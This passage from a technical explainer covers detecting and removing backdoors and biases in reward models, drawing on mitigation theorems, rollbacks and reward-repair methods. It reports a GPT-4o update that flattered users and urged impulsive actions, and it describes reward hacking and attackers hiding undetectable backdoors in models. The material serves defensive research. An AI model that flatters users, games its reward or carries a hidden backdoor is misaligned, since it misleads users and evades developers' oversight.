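The u cancels, so the answer is x + y if all three calls are right. Suppose n = 100 and P wrongly returns 7 for 20 + 30. With u = 64, the first call gives 84. The second gives 30 − 64 = −34, which wraps around to 66, and the third gives 84 + 66 = 150, which wraps around to 50. Only u = 0 and u = 30 would make one of the calls compute 20 + 30.

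All three calls are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time, less than the 85% for a single call. But repeating a single call to a faulty sum gives the same wrong answer every time, while each new u gives another chance to avoid the errors. The chance that the correct answer lacks a majority is about 1% after 101 repetitions with different values of u, and about 0.05% after 201.

This works because addition links the answer to one sum with the answers to many others. Linear functions have a similar property. Suppose the true function is h(x) = 2x + 1, and a model computes it correctly everywhere except at x = 3, where it returns 100 instead of 7. The model returns 3 at x = 1 and 5 at x = 2. The line through these two points rises by 2 at each step, so it reaches 7 at x = 3. The calculation never uses the model's value at x = 3, so it gives the same result whether or not that value is wrong.

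The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues does this for functions of many variables. To find the value at a target point x\*, it picks two other points, x and x′, on a straight line with x\*, at distances r and r′ from it. It then computes

λ = r / (r − r′)

estimate = (1 − λ) · f(x) + λ · f(x′)

where f is the suspect model. In the example r = 2 and r′ = 1, so λ = 2 and the estimate is −3 + 10 = 7. The algorithm repeats this with many pairs of points and takes the median, so that a few corrupt values cannot change the result much.

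Randomised smoothing, an existing defence, averages a model's answers near the target, so an attacker who knows the target can defeat it by corrupting every point nearby. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore choose the points so that x and x′, each taken alone, are equally likely to be anywhere in the domain. If the model is wrong on only a small share of the domain, most pairs avoid the errors wherever the attacker put them. The algorithm also discards pairs that would magnify small errors too much. If 1% of the model's values are bad, they prove that at most 32% of the remaining pairs contain a bad value, which is too few to control the median.

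The result would be very useful for restoration if it applied to learned reward models, because it turns good average accuracy into a guarantee for every input, including those a policy or an attacker would seek out.

### What counts as clean

Many different models can pass the same accuracy test. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor broadly, as any procedure that picks one of these models adversarially. In their remedy, canonicalisation, the defender fixes a distribution of clean models before seeing the suspect model, and this distribution depends only on the true data. A secure backdoor mitigator is a procedure that turns any sufficiently accurate model into an accurate model that is essentially indistinguishable from a draw from that distribution. The output is therefore almost independent of what the attacker did. This matches the aim of recovering a model as good as the one developers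 would have had without the corruption, which may still contain honest mistakes.

A local mitigator takes one input and returns the clean answer for it, as the linear algorithm does. It does not produce a repaired model, so it has to run again for each score. The number of queries it makes to the suspect model does not grow with the number of variables, and it needs no labelled data beyond what the accuracy check uses. Learning a linear function from scratch, by comparison, takes a number of labelled examples at least proportional to the number of variables.

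A global mitigator produces a whole clean model. The one in the paper applies to functions of yes-or-no features, coded as +1 and −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of features, such as feature 2 times feature 5. The method requires the function to be "Fourier-heavy", meaning that every non-zero weight has an absolute value of at least some τ, and the suspect model's mean squared error to be at most (τ/6)².

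Suppose τ = 0.6, so the permitted error is 0.01. A model this accurate can provably shift each weight by at most τ/3, which is 0.2 here. In the suspect model, the products that belong in the true function therefore have weights of at least 0.4, and all others have at most 0.2. A known search algorithm can pick out the large weights by querying the model, and it finds the same products however the attacker used the permitted error. The defender then discards the suspect model's weights and estimates new ones from trusted labelled data. For some classes of function, this is believed to be much faster than learning from random examples alone.

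Both kinds of mitigator have two preconditions. First, the suspect model must have good average accuracy, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled samples. Second, the true function must have a suitable structure, such as being close to linear, and the inputs must follow a known distribution, which is uniform in the paper's theorems. The defender generally has to assume the second precondition, and if it is false, the guarantee no longer holds. Neither kind of mitigator requires any assumption about how the attacker altered the model.

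### Why the guarantee weakens

The linear method magnifies small errors, and more so as the number of variables grows. In the example with h(x) = 2x + 1, if the model returned 3.1 at x = 1 and 4.9 at x = 2, the estimate at x = 3 would be 6.7 instead of 7, so errors of 0.1 would become an error of 0.3. If the two points had been at distances of 1 and 0.99 from the target, λ would have been 100, and errors of 0.1 could have produced an error as large as 19.9.

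In high dimensions, the second case is typical. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In 10 dimensions, only one in 1,024 random points is within half a radius of the centre. So two random points on a line through the centre are usually almost the same distance from it, which makes λ large.

Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee an error of at most δ with n variables if the model is within δ/(20n) of the truth on at least 99% of inputs. With 1,000 variables and δ = 0.1, that margin is 0.000005. They give an improved method for labels with harmless random noise, in which the error grows roughly as n^0.9 instead of n when n is large, but it also needs labelled data.

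For polynomials of degree d, the guarantee allows an error of up to 4 · (80nd²)^d times the original. With 100 variables and degree 2, this factor is about four billion. Better algorithms could reduce it only to a limit, at least if the defender wants the true value at every point. For example, on a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, a function that is 0 everywhere and one that equals 1 minus the squared distance from the centre differ by less than 0.1 on 99.5% of the ball, but by 1 at the centre. A model that returns 0 everywhere is close to both functions on nearly all of the ball, so its answers cannot show which value at the centre is correct.

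A defender with enough trusted data could always discard the suspect model and train a new one. Mitigation is only worthwhile if it takes fewer resources than retraining, and Goldwasser and colleagues explain why no method can achieve that for every distribution. Having the suspect model lets the defender query it on chosen inputs, while ordinary learning uses random examples. But a theorem Feldman proved in 2009 implies that such queries give almost no advantage to a learner that must work on every distribution. The learner can collect a moderately large random sample, treat it as the whole population, and answer its own queries from it.

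Some tasks also have no structure to use. If each input's true label is an independent coin flip, knowing the correct labels for a million inputs doesn't help predict the next one. A mitigator can then do little more than keep a table of the answers it has seen, and a learner with about the same number of random examples would do as well.

### Recovering the exact answer

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender a different task. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that labels each input 0 or 1. One input, the trigger, is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker produces a second function that gives the trigger a different label but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and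 must say which. Because there are only two possible labels, deciding whether the input's label is corrupt is equivalent to recovering the label f gives it.

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who determines the true labels | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input at risk | The attacker | Chance |
| What the defender can use | The model's outputs and, for some methods, trusted labels | The model's full description and outputs, but no trusted labels |
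| What counts as success | An accurate answer that the attacker could barely influence | Telling whether the model's answer to this input is corrupt |

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could start with a function that has an oddity at that input and produce the second function by removing the oddity. The defender could not then tell an inserted backdoor from a removed one.

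With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defender trains a new model on a random sample of the suspect model's own labels and uses it to predict the label of the given input. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and rejects the suspect model's label for that input if most predictions disagree with it. Each sample must be small enough to probably miss the corrupt inputs, but large enough to learn from.

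Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker has altered one input in a million. Samples of about 200,000 inputs have at most a 20% chance of including a corrupt one, and the proof guarantees that the defender is right at least 98.5% of the time. If the attacker has altered one input in a thousand, the same argument guarantees nothing better than guessing. Christiano and colleagues prove that no defender can do much better, because the chance of failure must grow in proportion to the VC dimension times ε until the defender can only guess. Modern neural networks have very large VC dimensions, so the guarantee is useful for them only when the changes are extremely rare.

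That strategy can take exponential time. A fast defence exists for any class that a fast algorithm can learn, but under standard cryptographic assumptions none exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits. An attacker can scramble a circuit so that even a defender with the trigger cannot tell from the circuit's description whether the backdoor is there.

An attacker has fewer ways to hide an error in a simpler model. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a branch that affects only one input in a million is about 20 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 end points, a random input has less than a 0.05% chance of going through more than 20 questions, so the defender can reject any input that does. This check is much faster than relearning the tree. A similar check would be useful for neural networks, but a reward model built on a large language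 model has no obvious equivalent of branch depth.

### Would it work on a reward model?

Applying these theorems to reward models is an inference. Self-correction needs a rule that connects the true score of one answer with the true scores of others. Differences between scores don't provide one. The gap between answers A and B equals the gap between A and any third answer M plus the gap between M and B, but a reward model gives each answer a single score, so M's score always cancels. If a backdoor adds ten points to A, the ten points remain whichever M the defender chooses. Comparing through a third answer could help with a judge that compares two answers directly and errs only on one particular pair.

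A specification written as a checklist is more promising. If each of 20 criteria is worth a fixed number of points, the specified reward is linear in the criteria. A short set of rules, such as "reject dangerous instructions, otherwise prefer accurate answers", is a shallow decision tree, and such trees are Fourier-heavy. A standard such as "be honest but kind" has no known structure like this. A hand-written reward may well have such a structure, but developers can compute that reward directly, so they do not need mitigation.

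Even with a checklist, the reward model takes text as input rather than criteria. To query it at a chosen point, someone would have to write an answer that meets exactly the criteria the algorithm selects. All answers that meet the same criteria would also have to deserve the same score. The theorems also assume uniformly distributed inputs, but in real answers some combinations of criteria are common and others almost never occur.

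Developers can check average agreement, but the required level is high. Suppose the specification uses a decision tree three questions deep to accept or reject answers. Its non-zero weights are then at least 0.25 in size, and the global method requires the reward model to be wrong on no more than (0.25/12)² of cases, or about 0.04%. To be 95% confident of this, developers would need about 6,900 labelled cases with no disagreements.

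Noisy human labels make this harder. In the confident-answer example, even a perfect reward model's rankings would differ from 27% of individual human choices. Developers would need to average repeated judgments or find more reliable labels.

The method fails when the error is widespread, even if the structure is right. Suppose the true function is still 2x + 1, but the suspect model computes 2.5x + 1. It returns 3.5 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 2, and the line through these points gives 8.5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 7. All the model's points lie on the same wrong line, so the correction reproduces the error.

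The bonus for confidence behaves the same way. R-hat = a + 0.5c is linear in accuracy and tone, and self-correction would return it unchanged. Checking scores across all combinations of accuracy and tone would show that R-hat fails the accuracy precondition, because it overrates every fully confident answer by half a point. But R-hat would still pass a check limited to whether it ranks the reference pairs correctly. Developers who relied on that check could run the correction and believe R-hat is clean while the whole bias remains.

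Self-correction is therefore better suited to tampering that affects a few inputs than to a bias learned from the training data, which is likely to affect many answers. Removing such a bias requires information from outside the current model, such as an earlier version without the bias or labels that separate tone from accuracy.

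## Is it enough to go back to an earlier version?

An earlier version of the reward model can supply this outside information if someone has kept it. Developers can reload the saved model (a rollback), retrain from the data and settings they used before the change, or train the current model further with a penalty for departing from the earlier one. None of these requires finding the error. For example, going back from R-hat = a + 0.5c to a saved R-hat = a removes the bonus for confidence even if nobody knew about it.

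Going back to an earlier version is reliable only if that version was right and developers know roughly when the fault arrived. Otherwise they may choose a version that already has it. Suppose the fault is equally likely to have arrived with any of the last five updates. Undoing the latest update has a 20% chance of removing it, and undoing the latest three has a 60% chance. Undoing all five is certain to remove it, but also loses every improvement those updates made. A test for the fault would let developers find the responsible update by checking at most three saved versions, but they have no such test when the divergence cannot be observed.

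### A rollback that did not go back far enough

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

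Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose a balanced answer leads a flattering one by 0.10 points, and each of three changes reduces the lead by 0.04. Any one change leaves the balanced answer ahead by 0.06, so testing the changes separately would reveal no problem, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02. Undoing any one of them would put the balanced answer back in front, so a successful reversal would not show which change caused the problem.

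OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, the fault in this version, but the release process did not include a test for it.

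OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a clearer warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, where three employees say that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. In both accounts, people who talked to the model noticed something the metrics missed.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The rollback replaced the policy, but OpenAI still had to change the rewards it would use for later training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction would carry heavy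 weight.

The same statement described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, released in late March, was sycophantic too. Fortune quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blaming "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March update's gains in maths, science and coding. Neither account includes measurements of how sycophantic the two versions were, so it is unclear how much of the problem the rollback removed.

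In principle, developers could have kept those gains by repeating the March training with the same maths and coding data but without whatever had made the model flatter people. They would have needed to know what that was, whereas to roll back they only needed to know when the flattery began.

### Fixing the reward does not fix what it has already shaped

A year later, OpenAI traced an odder habit to a single reward signal (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). Its models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem especially alarming at the time.

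Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they clustered in answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy answer had about 78 times as many as a non-Nerdy one.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward designed to encourage the playful Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The search worked because people had already noticed the words and could count them. A reward that scored agreement slightly higher would have been much harder to trace this way.

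OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. It also described a feedback loop in which the reward makes the words more common in a model's outputs, and some of those outputs are then used for fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This fits the feedback loop explanation, but OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the effect of the data from the direct effect of the reward.

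OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a workaround, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the wording, which forbids talk of these creatures unless it is clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without the instruction.

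Repairing a reward changes what later training will encourage, but it does not change the policies that developers have already trained on the faulty reward, or the text those policies have written. In the confident-answer example, training on the faulty R-hat at β = 0.1 produced a policy that gave the wrong answer 73% of the time. If developers then repair the reward completely, so that it equals R-S, and train again with the biased policy as the new reference policy, the formula for the optimal policy gives the following.

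| Reference policy | Wrong answers before training on R-S | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 31% | 2% |
| Policy trained on the faulty R-hat | 73% | 55% | 5% |

Even with a perfect reward, the policy is wrong more often than right at β = 0.5, because the KL penalty keeps it close to the biased reference policy. Developers who restore a reward model should therefore also restore the reference policy, or loosen the penalty and accept the risk of doing so.

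A model can learn a habit from its fine-tuning data even if every reward is now correct. Suppose a phrase appears in 0.1% of ordinary text but in 4% of an affected model's answers. If that model writes a fifth of the next model's fine-tuning data and the rest is ordinary text, the phrase appears in 0.88% of the new data, almost nine times the ordinary rate. A model that imitates these data will overuse the phrase.

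A repaired reward model can also develop the same fault again. If an affected policy writes both answers in every new comparison, always in a confident tone, the comparisons give developers no evidence they can use to remove the bonus for confidence.

### Holding a model near its earlier version

Developers often want to keep training a model without disturbing its existing behaviour. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compares seven ways of doing this. The experiments used small language models, so any lesson for reward models is an inference.

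In one experiment, Gemma-2b-it was trained to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training examples, a user suggested a correct answer and asked the assistant to confirm it, and the assistant always agreed. The model improved at maths, but it also began to confirm wrong answers, even to questions it answered correctly when asked directly. This habit spread to questions about capital cities and medicine. The training data fitted two rules equally well, "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user", and the model moved towards the wrong one.

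The researchers tried to prevent such changes with a small set of examples of good behaviour, which they call alignment data. The simplest method mixes these examples into the training data. Another uses them for a KL penalty, which compares the model's predictions with those of its earlier version. Suppose the earlier model gives three possible next words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the recorded answer uses the first. Ordinary training pushes the first word towards 100%. The penalty is zero only when all three probabilities stay the same, so it also preserves the probabilities of the other two words, which the recorded answer doesn't contain.

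The difference mattered most in an experiment with Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained this model to give harmful medical advice and tried to stop the harmful behaviour from spreading to other subjects. Mixing in about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers did not help, and slightly worsened the model's answers to general questions. Giving the examples more weight did help, but then the model learned the medical task less well. The two methods with the best trade-offs were the KL penalty and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

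The penalty also did well in the maths experiment, though a method that adjusts each training step to avoid conflict with the alignment data did better. These results varied widely across six training runs. In both experiments, a person could have seen from the training data that something might go wrong, and the researchers warn that subtler biases may be harder to contain.

The choice of alignment data also mattered. Only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject; corrections about capital cities did not. In a simpler test, Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to assign colours to points, each paired with a word. They then swapped the colours of points paired with positive-emotion words, and accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding a single word from another category usually restored the colours for that word and little else. Adding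 five words from one category helped more widely, but accuracy on negative-emotion words was slow to recover.

This is a serious limit when the divergence is hidden, because developers do not know which cases need protecting. A penalty towards an earlier model has the advantage of needing no labels, since the earlier model's scores would take their place. Developers could run the old and new reward models on a very broad collection of answers and penalise any change in the gaps between scores.

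The balance between old and new is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the earlier reward model gives no bonus for confidence, but new training data would produce a bonus of 0.5. If c is the new bonus, the developer could choose it by minimising

(c − 0.5)² + λ · c²

where λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1 the bonus is 0.25, and with λ = 4 it is 0.1. Now suppose the earlier model had the faulty bonus of 0.5 and the new data would correctly remove it. A penalty with λ = 4 then keeps the bonus at 0.4. The stronger the penalty, the more the result depends on the earlier model having been right.

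### Updates that break what worked

An update can improve a model on average and still make it wrong on many cases it used to get right. If a reward model's accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, the update may have corrected 2% of cases and broken none, or corrected 12% and broken 10%. The only way to tell is to compare the two versions case by case.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, made this comparison for policies. They trained models with DPO and with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model's scores. GPT-4 Turbo judged between 20% and 54% of the updated models' answers to be worse than the earlier models' answers, depending on the dataset and method. The paper calls these cases negative flips.

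Their remedy adds a training term that pulls the model back only on cases where the update seems to have made it worse. With PPO, these are cases where a reward model scores the earlier model's answer higher, and with DPO, cases where the earlier model gave the dataset's preferred answer a higher probability. The researchers compared this with applying the term to every case. For some of the models, the table gives the share of answers GPT-4 Turbo judged worse than before, then the share it judged better.

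| Training data and method | Standard training | Pull back on every case | Pull back only where worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, PPO | 26.5% / 32.2% | 29.3% / 33.1% | 24.1% / 36.4% |
| General instructions, DPO | 39.9% / 35.4% | 32.2% / 41.5% | 31.9% / 45.9% |
| Summaries, DPO | 48.2% / 27.2% | 34.1% / 51.8% | 23.1% / 56.8% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO | 32.2% / 50.0% | 36.0% / 42.8% | 28.3% / 44.1% |

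The selective version reduced the damage in all four rows, but in the last row it also reduced the share of answers that improved. It also preserved some skills that the preference data did not target. On a set of school maths problems, training a model with DPO on general instructions reduced its score from about 40% to 5%. With the selective term, the score fell to about 25%.

These figures depend heavily on the judge. For DPO on general instructions, the share of answers that had become worse was 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 24.1% with Llama 3 70B and 55.9% with a reward model. The method has the same weakness when it relies on a reward model to decide what counts as worse. R-hat scores the confident, wrong answer above the hesitant, partly right one, so if an update replaced the hesitant answer with the wrong one, the method would treat the change as an improvement and leave it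 alone. A penalty on every case avoids this problem because it needs no judge, but it also holds back good changes.

### Removing the examples responsible

Sometimes developers cannot go back to an earlier version but still have the data that caused the fault. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, developed a way to find harmful training examples and erase their influence. It starts from a set of known failures with the correct answers. The method trains the model a little further on these failures, with a penalty that keeps it close to its old settings. It then calculates, for each original training example z,

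r(z) = log p(z | old model) − log p(z | model after learning the failures)

where p is the probability the model gives to the example's recorded label. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, r is about 1.1, which suggests that the example conflicts with the corrections. If it rises from 0.6 to 0.8, r is about −0.3, and the example can stay. To erase the conflicting examples, the method trains the model to make their recorded labels less likely, again with a penalty for moving too far. The researchers preferred this to retraining from scratch, because a new training run may produce a very different model and lose other good properties.

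They tested the method on image classifiers after deliberately mislabelling some training images, for instance by swapping cat and dog labels. It found the mislabelled images sooner than the earlier methods they compared it with. Fine-tuning without the examples it selected corrected many failures, including ones not used in its search, and did little harm elsewhere. In another test, they added random visual noise to some images. The method mostly selected other images, and removing those repaired the model better than removing all the noisy ones, so the most damaged-looking data are not always what caused a fault.

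This approach needs known failures as well as the original training data, so it cannot start on a divergence that nobody has seen. It also assumes that particular examples are to blame, which is false in the confident-answer example, where accuracy and confidence always go together in the reference pairs. Suppose learning from some failures corrects R-hat to R-S. The probability of choosing the accurate answer in these pairs then falls from 82% to 73%, so r is positive for every pair where someone chose the accurate answer and negative for every pair where someone chose the wrong one. Removing all the examples with a positive r would delete every correct choice and keep the mistakes. The fault came from a comparison that nobody made, which cannot be added by deleting data.

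### What developers would have to keep

The list below of records developers would need is an inference from the two OpenAI incidents and the methods above, not an established standard.

| Record | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Saved copies of every reward model, policy and reference policy | Reloading an earlier model, or training a new policy from an unaffected starting point |
| The reward signals in each training run, with their weights | Undoing a change such as the thumbs-up signal |
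| All training data, with dates and the model or person that produced each item | Leaving out data collected after the change or written by an affected policy |
| Training code, settings and random seeds | Repeating an earlier training run closely |
| Samples of outputs from training, with the score from each signal | Tracing a habit to the reward that encouraged it |
| Dated copies of the specification and the instructions to labellers | Distinguishing a fault from a deliberate change of policy |
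| Test results and testers' comments for each version | Estimating when the fault appeared |

Developers most need to know which model wrote each piece of data when the fault is hard to describe. OpenAI could filter its data for "goblin", but no filter can pick out every answer that is slightly too agreeable. With a record of authorship, developers could remove everything an affected model wrote, though they would lose a lot of good text. If they suspect tampering, they would also need copies that the attacker could not have altered.

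It is harder to find out when a fault began than to restore an earlier version. OpenAI first saw the goblin habit clearly after GPT-5.1, but says it may have started earlier. Complete records would let developers return to any point in a model's history, but if the fault was there from the start, they would need new labels they can trust.

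## What can reference data correct?

Developers can use trusted labels to measure how often a reward model is wrong and to train the errors out of it. Even measuring the error rate takes a surprising number of labels.

Suppose someone draws n cases at random, checks each against the specification and finds no disagreement. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, so

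upper bound ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Developers can rule out an error rate above about 1% with 300 checks without a disagreement. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such checks, or 1,000 hours of work at two minutes each. A single disagreement among the 30,000 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000.

The checks also have to be independent. Rewording 300 questions a hundred times each gives 30,000 cases, but if errors depend mainly on the question, they reveal little more than the original 300.

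The bound applies only to the kind of case developers sampled. In the earlier example, R-hat scores answers with invented sources one point above ordinary answers. Suppose developers want to be 95% confident that answers with invented sources make up at most 1% of what the trained policy writes.

| Answers that developers check | Largest share of invented sources they can accept there | Clean checks needed |
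|---|---|---|
| The reference policy's, before training at β = 0.5 | 1 in 730 | 2,200 |
| The reference policy's, before training at β = 0.1 | 1 in 2.2 million | 6.5 million |
| The trained policy's | 1 in 100 | 300 |

Checking the trained policy is far cheaper, but developers have to train a new policy and repeat the check after every correction.

### Why unlabelled answers are not enough

Developers usually have far more unlabelled answers than labelled ones, but without further assumptions they cannot estimate the error rate from R-hat's scores on unlabelled answers alone. For any collection of pairs, the specification might agree with R-hat on every pair or disagree on every pair. The answers and scores are the same in both cases, so any estimate based on them must also be the same, although the true error rate is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

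An assumption about how errors arise can make it possible to estimate how accurate reward models are. Suppose three reward models each rank many pairs, and any two of them agree 82% of the time. If they are equally accurate, better than chance and make their mistakes independently, each must be right 90% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. But they could also agree this often if all three were wrong together on a fifth of the pairs and made independent mistakes on the rest, in which case each would be right only about 70% of the time. The rankings could look exactly the same in both cases, so developers need labels from elsewhere to tell which is true.

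### Repairing a reward instead of replacing it

When developers have some trusted comparisons, they could train a new reward model on them, but this discards whatever the old one got right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the old reward and learns a correction g to add to it. Some g always exists that turns the old reward into the true one, and it may be much simpler than the whole reward. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), repeats four steps:

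1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Run this policy and a fixed reference policy several times each. Pair every trajectory from one with every trajectory from the other, and ask people which they prefer.
3. Sort all the comparisons so far by whether the original reward ranked the two trajectories as people did.
4. Train g afresh on all the comparisons.

Training a policy on the reward exposes places where the reward is too high, because optimization pushes the policy toward them. The comparisons in step 2 therefore tend to concern the errors that currently do the most damage.

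In step 4, the method minimises

preference loss of (original reward + g)
+ λ₁ · average of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] over pairs where the original reward agreed with people
+ λ₂ · average of g(preferred)² over pairs where it disagreed

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the two trajectories in a pair, and g(τ) is the total correction along trajectory τ. The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss. The λ₁ term discourages changes to trajectories that the original reward already ranked correctly. When the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, g could fix the ranking by raising the preferred trajectory's reward or lowering the other's, and the preference loss is the same either way. The λ₂ term penalises raising the preferred trajectory's reward, so g mostly lowers the reward of the one people rejected. Both weights shrink as agreeing comparisons accumulate, so the preferences can eventually override these assumptions.

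A small example, adapted from the paper, shows why it matters which score changes. The policy chooses one of four options, and the original reward is wrong only for option A.

| Option | True reward | Original reward | After one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | below 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C (the reference policy's choice) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first policy chooses A. People prefer C, so the method lowers A's reward, and the next policy chooses D, the best option. If the method had instead raised C's reward above 4, the next policy would have chosen C, and every later comparison would have been between C and itself. With 1,000 options, a method that compared two at random would need about 500 comparisons on average before one included A.

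Now suppose B is really worth 5, though the original reward still gives it 1. The first repair goes as before, and people then prefer D to C. The original reward also ranks D above C, so the repair stops at D, and nobody compares B with anything. The resulting policy is better than the reference policy but falls 2 points short of the best one. The researchers use a similar example to show that the method can fail without extra exploration.

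They prove that total regret for a version with such exploration grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, if the total reward is linear in known features. They left this exploration out of their experiments because it is intractable for complex rewards. For the version they tested, they prove only that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This proof assumes noiseless, regret-based labels for every pair of trajectories that the two policies can produce.

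### How well the repair worked

The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks.

| Task | What was wrong with the original reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | Ignored their political cost | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Put financial cost before health | 1,521 |
| Controlling highway traffic | Rewarded average speed instead of short commutes | 361 |
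| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counted visiting a sprinkler as watering | 361 |

Every label was simulated from the true reward, with Bradley-Terry noise, because so many expert judgments would have cost too much. The comparisons also overlap heavily. For example, the 361 comparisons in a traffic round came from 19 trajectories of each policy.

After two rounds, PBRR performed substantially better than all the alternatives on every task except traffic, where it matched learning a reward from scratch. Other alternatives kept the original reward but penalised departures from the reference policy, or learned an additive correction differently. In a later test with nine random seeds, PBRR significantly outperformed every alternative in at least one round on every task except traffic. No alternative significantly outperformed it on any task after the first round of comparisons.

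The tomato task shows how the alternatives failed. After 1,800 comparisons, learning from scratch produced a reward for entering any square with a tomato, so the policy stayed on one such square instead of watering the rest. Residual reward modelling, an existing method that also learns an additive correction, compared only trajectories from its own policy. These all headed for the sprinkler, so it learned to value the three tomatoes along the way but learned nothing about the others. When the researchers gave PBRR the ordinary preference loss, the policy learned to copy the reference policy, as in the example where the method raises C.

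Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one left performance largely unchanged, and the researchers concluded that the policy's coverage matters more than its skill. This is encouraging for restoration, because developers may not have a trustworthy policy from before the fault.

The original reward had to contain useful information. PBRR didn't reach near-optimal performance on the tomato task when it started from a random neural network. It could repair rewards that were too low in places, though this took more comparisons in the tomato task. Performance also fell when the researchers doubled the noise setting, so that a pair formerly labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

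All of these experiments repaired hand-written rewards, so applying the method to a learned reward model is an extrapolation. The method also needs people who can judge whole trajectories. An insulin trajectory can run to 5,760 steps, which the researchers split into three 1,920-step parts for comparison. A simulator can add up the true reward over each part, but a doctor comparing two records of that length might miss the event that matters.

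The λ₁ term is also weak for restoration because it relies on correct rankings as evidence of correct scores. In the confident-answer example, R-hat ranks every reference pair correctly but scores every confident answer half a point too high. If developers included these pairs, the λ₁ term would make g less likely to remove the extra half point.

New comparisons could help, such as one between the confident, wrong answer and the hesitant, partly right one. Labellers who follow the specification would choose the partly right answer 60% of the time. The method would count these choices as disagreements with R-hat and lower the wrong answer's score. But if the labellers share R-hat's bias, they would choose the wrong answer 52.5% of the time. The method would then count most comparisons as agreements and protect the scores that need to change.

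### Using the reward model to find its own failures

PBRR finds errors by training a new policy in every round. Another approach uses R-hat's scores to steer a language model towards answers that R-hat misjudges. REFORM, from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang), takes this approach.

The method starts from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One failure is a new answer that is still better than the rejected answer but scores lower. Another is a new answer that is still worse than the preferred answer but scores higher.

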